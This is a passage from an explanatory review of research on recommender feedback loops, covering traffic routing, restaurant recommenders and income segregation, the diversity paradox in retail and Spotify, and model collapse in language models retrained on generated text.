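These figures leave out the other cars on the road. If 1,000 rerouted drivers save a minute each and delay 10,000 others by ten seconds each, total travel time rises, but a study that counts only the rerouted drivers would show a gain. Cornacchia and colleagues average over every car, so the two sets of results are hard to compare.

Arora and colleagues also simulated only one adoption level, on one day in December 2020, when the pandemic had reduced traffic. They expect larger savings as congestion returns. The results for Rome give some reason to doubt this, at least if a large share of drivers use the app.

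### Spreading drivers out

In 2023, Pedreschi and colleagues proposed route diversification as a remedy, which means giving drivers different routes even when they make similar trips. They cite research that about 98% of roads are underused. Nanni and Pappalardo (2023), in *Navigation services and urban sustainability*, found in simulations that adding some randomness to suggested routes may reduce emissions. Pedreschi also co-wrote *A computational framework for quantifying route diversification in road networks* (2025), on measuring the variety of routes.

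Randomness gives some drivers a poor route without benefiting anyone. *Popularity-based Alternative Routing* (2024) describes Polaris, a more selective method that takes the popularity of roads into account. *The urban impact of AI* (Mauro, Minici and Pappalardo, 2026) reports that in two simulations of routing methods in Florence, Milan and Rome, prioritizing varied routes spread traffic more evenly and lowered CO2 emissions.

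TomTom's eco-friendly routes followed much the same pattern as the others in the three-city study, because a route loses its environmental advantage when everyone takes it. Mauro and colleagues cite a study by Perez-Prada and colleagues in which widespread eco-routing in congested traffic cut CO2 by 10% but lengthened travel times by 28%. It also raised people's exposure to nitrogen oxides by 20%, even though the cars emitted less of them.

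### Retraining and the choice of venues

Research on recommenders for restaurants, shops and other venues comes closer to Pedreschi's argument, because it includes retraining. He did not co-write either of the two studies described here, but Mauro and colleagues thank him for discussions, and the journal lists him as one of three editors of their paper.

Mauro and colleagues worked with 166,306 visits that 1,083 people in New York had recorded on the app Foursquare in 2012 and 2013. They trained seven recommenders on the first 210 days and then simulated the remaining three months or so. They kept the time and type of each real visit, such as dinner at a restaurant, and simulated only the choice of venue. The person picked one of the recommender's suggestions with a probability equal to the adoption rate. Otherwise she chose for herself, either returning to a place she knew or trying a new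 one. The chance of trying a new one was 0.6 × S^(−0.21), where S is the number of places she had already visited, so someone who knew 20 places would explore about a third of the time. They retrained the recommender each week on data that included the simulated visits.

At full adoption, all the recommenders made individuals spread their visits more evenly. MultiVAE, a neural network, had the strongest effect, lowering the average Gini coefficient of one person's visits from about 0.2 to 0.09. But it raised the Gini coefficient for the whole city from about 0.48 to 0.70, because people were largely trying the same new places. The most popular tenth of venues had 33% of the links between people and venues in the original data, but 57% of the first-time visits in the simulation. A second simulation with data from Tokyo gave similar results.

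Calling the first effect a rise in individual diversity slightly overstates it, because the Gini coefficient does not measure how many places a person visits. Someone who alternates between two cafés scores a perfect 0.

The effect on the city also depended on the algorithm. ItemKNN, an older method, suggests venues that share visitors with the ones a person already goes to. It slightly reduced the concentration, to 0.44. Two of the neural or factor-based methods also reduced it a little until adoption was complete. The feedback loop alone is therefore not enough to cause the harm.

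Mauro and colleagues retrained every recommender, so they could not measure what retraining contributed. For MultiVAE, they compared weekly with daily retraining and found somewhat weaker effects with daily. If retraining were the main cause of the concentration, one might expect more frequent retraining to produce stronger effects.

### Retraining every week or training once

Weng, Chen and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Pappalardo and Mauro, added the missing comparison in *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*. They used phone location data from Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago to simulate 4,000 residents in each area (8,000 in Chicago), with equal numbers from neighbourhoods in each quarter of the income range. The residents kept their real schedules, and the recommender chose only where they ate. Each venue could take at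 most one and a half times its usual weekly visits from these residents, so a popular restaurant could fill up.

They simulated about three years by repeating six months of schedules. They compared a recommender retrained every week on the previous four months of visits with one trained only once, at the start, on real visits. Any difference between the two comes from retraining.

When the recommender was retrained weekly, 21 to 71% of venues, depending on the area and the algorithm, had no visits from simulated residents during a three-month period near the end of the simulation. The range was 5 to 30% when the recommender was trained only once. The table shows the results for Boston.

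| What the recommender ranks by | Accuracy | Segregation | Unvisited, retrained weekly | Unvisited, trained once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own past visits | 0.322 | 0.353 | 46% | 15% |
| Similar venues (ItemKNN) | 0.308 | 0.283 | 21% | 5% |
| Visits by similar people | 0.271 | 0.225 | 62% | 19% |
| Where everyone goes next | 0.066 | 0.182 | 47% | 12% |
| No recommender (real visits) | – | 0.291 | – | – |

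Much of this loss follows from the rules of the simulation. In the main setting the adoption rate is 1, so residents eat only where the recommender sends them. A café that gets no visits for four months drops out of the training data, and the recommender can never suggest it again. In a real city, some passersby would still go in. When Weng and colleagues lowered the adoption rate in Boston to between 0.25 and 0.75, fewer venues went unvisited.

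A venue counted as unvisited in this study can still have visitors, because the count leaves out the other people in the data, between 65,000 and 291,000 in each area, whose real visits Weng and colleagues left unchanged. The percentages are useful for comparing algorithms, but they don't forecast how many restaurants would close.

Weng and colleagues report that the losses fall mainly on less active, lower-income neighbourhoods. The association with activity is much stronger than the one with income. A one-standard-deviation increase in a neighbourhood's activity went with 48% lower odds that a venue there would go unvisited, compared with 8% lower odds for the same increase in income.

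### Who eats with whom

The segregation column measures whether people share venues with all income groups or mostly with one. For each person, Weng and colleagues average the income mix of the places she visits, weighted by the time she spends there. This gives her exposure τ to each of the four groups, and the four exposures add up to 1. The index is

S = (2/3) × Σ |τ_q − 1/4|, where the sum runs over the four income groups.

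Suppose a woman's exposures to the four groups are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. They differ from 0.25 by 0.15, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.15, which adds up to 0.4, and two-thirds of that is about 0.27. An even mix would give 0, and meeting only one group would give 1.

The most accurate algorithm, which ranks venues by the person's own past visits, left people 15 to 21% more segregated than they really were. ItemKNN left segregation about the same, and the other two algorithms reduced it. In Boston, the most accurate algorithm raised the segregation index for people from the poorest neighbourhoods from 0.360 to 0.413.

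Accuracy here means how well an algorithm, trained once, predicts the visits people made. People tend to return to the same places, so the algorithm that recommends those places is the most accurate. When people always follow it, they stop eating occasionally at unfamiliar places and so lose some contact with other income groups. Weng and colleagues conclude that companies that choose a recommender by accuracy will tend to choose the most segregating one. This held in every area, but the main comparison has only four algorithms, and few companies would build a recommender that only suggests places the customer already knows.

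Reducing segregation can also hurt businesses. The algorithm that learns from similar people mixed income groups more than in real life, but it left the most venues unvisited in all four areas because it sent everyone to the same ones. ItemKNN looks like the best compromise because it left the fewest venues unvisited, hardly changed segregation, and had an accuracy only 4 to 5% below the highest. It was also the mildest algorithm in New York and Tokyo.

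### Promoting less popular venues

A company could also keep its algorithm and adjust the ranking afterwards. Weng and colleagues tested a rule that mixes the algorithm's score for a venue with a bonus for being unpopular:

new score = (1 − λ) × algorithm's score + λ × bonus

The score and the bonus both range from 0 to 1, and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. With λ = 0.35, a famous restaurant with a score of 1 and no bonus gets a new score of 0.65. A little-known one with a score of 0.5 and the full bonus gets 0.325 + 0.35 = 0.675 and moves ahead.

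In Boston, they chose the strongest adjustment they had tested that reduced each algorithm's accuracy by no more than 15%. The number of unvisited venues fell by 54 to 75%. Segregation fell by 4 to 14% under three of the algorithms and rose by 1% under the fourth. The algorithm based on past visits still left people 13% more segregated than in reality, compared with 21% before the adjustment. These figures come from a single run of each algorithm, though tests with five runs at other adjustment strengths also showed large reductions in unvisited venues.

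The researchers also tried recommending unpopular venues in the same proportion as in each person's history. This hardly helped, since most people had visited few such places. The bonus worked because it was the same for everyone, regardless of their history.

The simulation can't show what the adjustment would cost a company. The simulated residents follow every suggestion, however poor, so the recommender can't lose users by promoting places they don't like. The venues also don't differ in quality, whereas some real restaurants are unpopular because their food is bad. A company could find out by applying the bonus for some of its users and checking whether they still follow the suggestions.

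## Shopping, music and generated text: diversity and concentration, 2024 to 2026

In the New York simulation, some recommenders spread each person's visits more evenly across venues but concentrated the city's visits in fewer venues. Researchers who study online shopping call this pattern the diversity paradox. Each person's choices become more varied (individual diversity rises), while everyone's choices taken together become less varied (collective diversity falls).

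Suppose a shop sells soap, tea and candles, and three customers buy two items each. Without recommendations, one buys only soap, another only tea and the third only candles. The shop then recommends soap and tea to everyone, and each customer buys one of each. Each customer now buys two kinds of product instead of one, but the shop sells only two kinds overall instead of three.

Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, found in simulations that common recommenders can lead individual customers to new products while concentrating overall sales on fewer products. These recommenders rely on past sales and ratings, so they can't suggest a product with little history, even if a customer would love it. Instead, she discovers products that are new to her but that many other people already buy.

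### The retail experiment

The Pisa group cites *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) as evidence of the paradox among real customers. In August 2013, a large retailer ran a two-week experiment on its Canadian website with 1,138,238 visitors. About a tenth of them saw products that other people had viewed along with the item on the page, and another tenth saw products that other people had bought along with it. The control group saw no recommendations.

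Both recommenders concentrated sales. With the recommender based on purchases, the top product subcategory accounted for 5.6% of purchases, against 2.2% in the control group, and the top five accounted for 14.5%, against 10.0%. Customers also combined purchases from more subcategories. Lee and Hosanagar conclude that people explored more, but in the same directions as one another.

The evidence that individuals bought a wider range is much weaker than the evidence that collective diversity fell. Most buyers bought only one item in the two weeks, so their purchases provide little information about variety, and most of the individual results were not statistically significant. Films were an exception, with higher individual diversity and lower collective diversity.

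Less popular products sold more than in the control group, but popular products gained more. If a niche product goes from 10 sales to 11 while a bestseller goes from 100 to 130, the niche product's share of their combined sales falls from 9.1% to 7.8%, although its maker is better off.

The experiment also barely tests the feedback loop. The retailer updated the recommenders every three days, but about three-quarters of the visitors saw no recommendations, so most of the new data came from people the recommenders had not influenced.

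### Evidence from Spotify

An experiment on Spotify had the opposite result. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, studied 852,937 subscribers who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, half of them saw ten podcasts that a neural network had chosen based on their music history. The others saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of their age, gender and country.

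Personalization increased podcast streams per user by 29%. Among people who played any podcasts, it reduced the variety of categories each person heard by about 11.5%, but listening differed more from person to person. The Gini coefficient for the 1,000 most popular podcasts fell from 0.692 to 0.642, so listening became less concentrated.

Much of the conflict with the retail experiment may come from the control groups. A bestseller list is a recommender that strongly concentrates choices, so replacing it with personal suggestions would tend to spread people's choices out. Holtz and colleagues did not test what would happen with no list. Their experiment also had no feedback loop, because the suggestions stayed the same throughout and disappeared once a person had played a podcast. The effects faded soon after the experiment ended.

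Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, compared the songs that subscribers chose themselves with those that algorithms chose for them. The songs people chose were usually more varied, and people whose listening became more varied over time tended to rely less on algorithms. People may turn to algorithms when they want more of the same, so this doesn't prove that the algorithms narrowed anyone's taste. Anderson and colleagues also found that, at similar levels of activity, listeners with varied tastes were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave Spotify. If variety is part of the reason they stay, Spotify has a commercial interest in preserving it.

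Knox and Datta (2020), in *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption*, found that people listened to a wider range of music after they started using Spotify. A wider range by itself makes any two people's listening more likely to overlap. For example, two people who each pick 10% of a catalogue at random will share about 5% of their combined items, and if they each pick 20%, they will share about 11%. After adjusting for the wider range, Knox and Datta found that Spotify made listeners less alike. This is the effect of the whole service, though, and its large catalogue may matter more than its recommender.

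### Two years of simulated choices

The retailer retrained its recommenders repeatedly, but the experiment lasted only two weeks. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (2026), Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, including Pedreschi, Pappalardo, Ferragina and Giannotti, simulated a much longer period. They used 1,021 Amazon customers' purchases of 1,448 items and the listening records of 366 users of the music site Last.fm, covering 9,254 artists. The Amazon items seem to be types of product, such as coffee, rather than individual products.

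Barlacchi and colleagues trained eight recommenders on the early months of real data and then simulated two years, retraining every month. They tested adoption rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. Take a customer who really bought three items on a certain day. She also buys three items that day in the simulation, and the computer chooses each one as follows:

1. It decides at random whether she follows the recommender, with a probability equal to the adoption rate.
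2. If she does, it draws an item from the recommender's top 20 for her, favouring those with higher scores.
3. If she doesn't, it draws from a set of candidates. Of these, 40% are items popular with everyone, 40% are items she has often bought before and 20% are new to her.

In the third step, the probability of each candidate is proportional to e^(V/τ), where τ reflects how readily the person has tried new things in the past and V is the item's appeal:

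V = G × log(1 + s) + λ/(1 + s) + noise

Here s is the number of times people have bought the item, G is the Gini coefficient of the customer's own purchases, and the term with λ is a bonus for rare items. (The published formula has one more term, which is the same for every item and so doesn't affect the choice.)

Without the bonus and the noise, and with τ set to 1, a customer with a G of 0.2 is 2.5 times as likely to pick an item with 999 past sales as one with 9. A customer with a G of 0.5 is ten times as likely to pick it. The rule therefore assumes that customers whose purchases are already uneven are more attracted to popular items.

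The results look different depending on whether one compares adoption rates or follows a single adoption rate over time.

| | Higher adoption, compared after two years | Later months, at the same adoption rate |
|---|---|---|
| Individual diversity | Amazon: little change, with clear gains under some recommenders. Last.fm: rises under all eight | Falls on both |
| Concentration | Amazon: generally rises. Last.fm: small and irregular changes | Rises on both, then slows |
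| Similarity between users | Amazon: more than doubles under three recommenders. Last.fm: rises by 15% at most | Amazon: rises. Last.fm: falls very slightly |

The largest effect came from SpectralCF, which uses patterns in the whole network of customers and items. On Amazon, it raised the collective Gini coefficient from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. Coffee, the most popular item in one example, sold 36% more at an adoption rate of 0.8 than at 0.2, while electrical outlets sold 86% less. ItemKNN, which had the mildest effect in the venue simulations, increased purchases of less popular items on Amazon and brought new listeners to little-known artists on Last.fm.

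Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the diversity paradox arises largely from comparing adoption rates at a single point in time. They call the gains in individual diversity illusory, because individual diversity falls over time at any fixed adoption rate.

### What the recommender can be blamed for

The decline over time is poor evidence against recommenders. Barlacchi and colleagues report it for all adoption rates, and their simulations include a rate of 0, at which nobody follows a recommendation. A more likely cause is the rule for unaided choices, under which popular items attract more purchases and so become more popular.

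Finding the recommender's own effect requires comparing different adoption rates in the same month. In this comparison, which Barlacchi and colleagues consider misleading, individual diversity often rises with adoption. Their simulation therefore supports the paradox more than their conclusion suggests.

The decline may also be partly an artefact of the measure. The individual Gini coefficient is defined over everything a person has consumed so far. If the monthly figures follow that definition, they can rise even when habits stay the same. Suppose a man buys coffee and one new product every month. After the first month his Gini coefficient is 0, because he has bought two products once each. After a year it is 0.42, because he has bought coffee 12 times and 12 other products once each.

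As in the New York study, the measure also leaves out everything a person has never consumed. The three customers who switched to soap and tea would score 0 both before and after, so their scores would not show the rise in their individual diversity. Lee and Hosanagar count everything on the site, including what a customer didn't buy. By that count, each of the three customers goes from 0.67 to 0.33.

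In the Last.fm results, individual listening became more even under SpectralCF, but the artists gained hardly any new listeners. Barlacchi and colleagues acknowledge that people were dividing their attention differently among artists they already knew. Anderson and colleagues point out that the Gini coefficient also ignores how similar the items are. A person who alternates between two string quartets scores the same as one who alternates between a string quartet and heavy metal.

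The rise in concentration with adoption on Amazon is stronger evidence, because it is a difference between people who follow the recommender and people who don't. But the feedback loop may contribute little to it. When Barlacchi and colleagues tested the recommenders before the simulation, the three that concentrated purchases most sharply suggested few of the Amazon items. SpectralCF suggested only 1.7%, or about 25 items, DCN-V2 suggested 4%, and BPR suggested 7%. The other five suggested between 39% and 71%. A recommender that offers everyone the same 25 items will concentrate purchases whether or not anyone retrains it. Weng and colleagues ran a version trained only once for restaurants, but Barlacchi and colleagues did not, so they can't separate the effect of retraining from the effect of recommending so few items.

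In the same test, SGL was the most accurate recommender on Amazon and also suggested the widest range of items, while SpectralCF was only the fifth most accurate. In this case, at least, a company would not have to give up accuracy to avoid the worst concentration.

The increase in similarity between Amazon customers over time needs the kind of correction that Knox and Datta made, because purchase histories will overlap more as they grow, even if nobody's tastes converge. The increase as adoption rises is harder to explain this way, particularly under SpectralCF, which steered customers to so few items.

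### Models retrained on generated text

Language models can have a feedback loop of their own, since companies train them on text from the web, some of which earlier models generated. Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that a model trained repeatedly on generated text loses variety and eventually deteriorates. They called this process model collapse.

Gambetta, Gezici and colleagues, including Pedreschi and Pappalardo, reproduced the effect with four small language models in *Learning by Surprise* (2024). They used Wikipedia articles, BBC news stories and abstracts of papers on language technology. Each model read the first 64 tokens (words or parts of words) of each of 1,000 human-written documents and continued it for up to 64 more. The researchers then trained the model further on the resulting texts, and repeated the cycle ten times.

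With Llama 2, the model they report on most fully, word variety in the generated texts fell by about 7.5% when they combined the three sources. Accuracy on a common-sense test, in which the model picks the most plausible ending to a passage, fell by about 23%. By the fifth cycle, a continuation about a Bulgarian church just repeated the words "The church is a". A model that the team retrained only on human documents lost no word variety and much less accuracy.

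Gambetta and colleagues suggest that models collapse because they learn from text they could already predict. They measure how surprising a document is to a model by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/m) × Σ log q), where m is the number of tokens and q is the probability the model gave each one.

Perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of one half, and 20 if it gives every token a probability of one in twenty. A Wikipedia passage that quoted the First Amendment to the US Constitution scored 1.6, while a technical abstract scored 44.5.

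Their remedy is to retrain the model on the 1,000 documents that score highest for surprise, recalculating the scores in every cycle. This preserved the variety of words about as well as training on randomly chosen human documents did, and gave slightly higher accuracy on the common-sense test. The model was also least likely to assign nearly all the probability to a single next word.

The method doesn't require anyone to label documents as human or generated, which is useful when nobody can reliably tell them apart. But nearly all the documents it selected were human, so much of its success may come from finding human text rather than from surprise itself. Human text was also easy to find, because the pool began with 15,000 human documents and gained 1,000 generated ones per cycle, and was still about 60% human at the end. The experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on a web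 where human writing is scarce.

A separate test gives better evidence that surprise matters. Gambetta and colleagues sorted 10,000 human and 10,000 generated documents by perplexity into ten groups each, and trained a fresh copy of Llama 2 on each group. In both sets, more surprising documents led to milder collapse. But generated documents did more damage than human ones, so surprise probably doesn't explain everything. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the current model has to score the whole pool in every cycle, and it would need an upper limit on perplexity to keep out random nonsense.

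### Keeping human data

The usual reply to fears of collapse is that companies can keep their human data and add generated text to it. Suppose a company starts with 1,000 human documents and generates 1,000 more in each of ten rounds. If each batch replaces the last, the human documents are gone after the first round, but if the company keeps everything, the human documents still make up an eleventh of the collection after the tenth, and the model continues to learn from them.

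Gambetta and colleagues review studies with conflicting findings on whether this is enough. Briesch and colleagues compared several ways of mixing the data and found that only a collection that kept growing preserved diversity, for up to 50 rounds. Alemohammad and colleagues found that human data delayed collapse without preventing it. Bohacek and Farid found that image generators collapsed whatever the proportion of generated images, but that retraining on real images could reverse the collapse.

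Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, argue that collapse has several definitions in the research and that the danger depends on the conditions researchers assume. They consider it a valid concern that carelessly produced, poor synthetic text could flood the internet and hold back future progress. The least realistic assumption is that synthetic text replaces all the human data, since companies have no reason to throw away text they already hold. The more serious risk is that new human writing becomes hard to find among generated text. Marking AI content could help with this.

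All of this evidence comes from experiments on models, without human writers, so it doesn't show whether people who write with AI are becoming more alike. A model that never collapses could still give everyone similar ideas. A student who asks a chatbot for suggestions might write a more varied essay than she would have alone, while her class, using the same chatbot, hands in similar essays. To detect this, researchers would have to assign people to write with or without AI, then measure both the variety within each text and the similarity between different people's texts. Creative writing would be a good place to start, because Guo and colleagues found that models retrained on their own output lost more variety in tasks that demanded more creativity.
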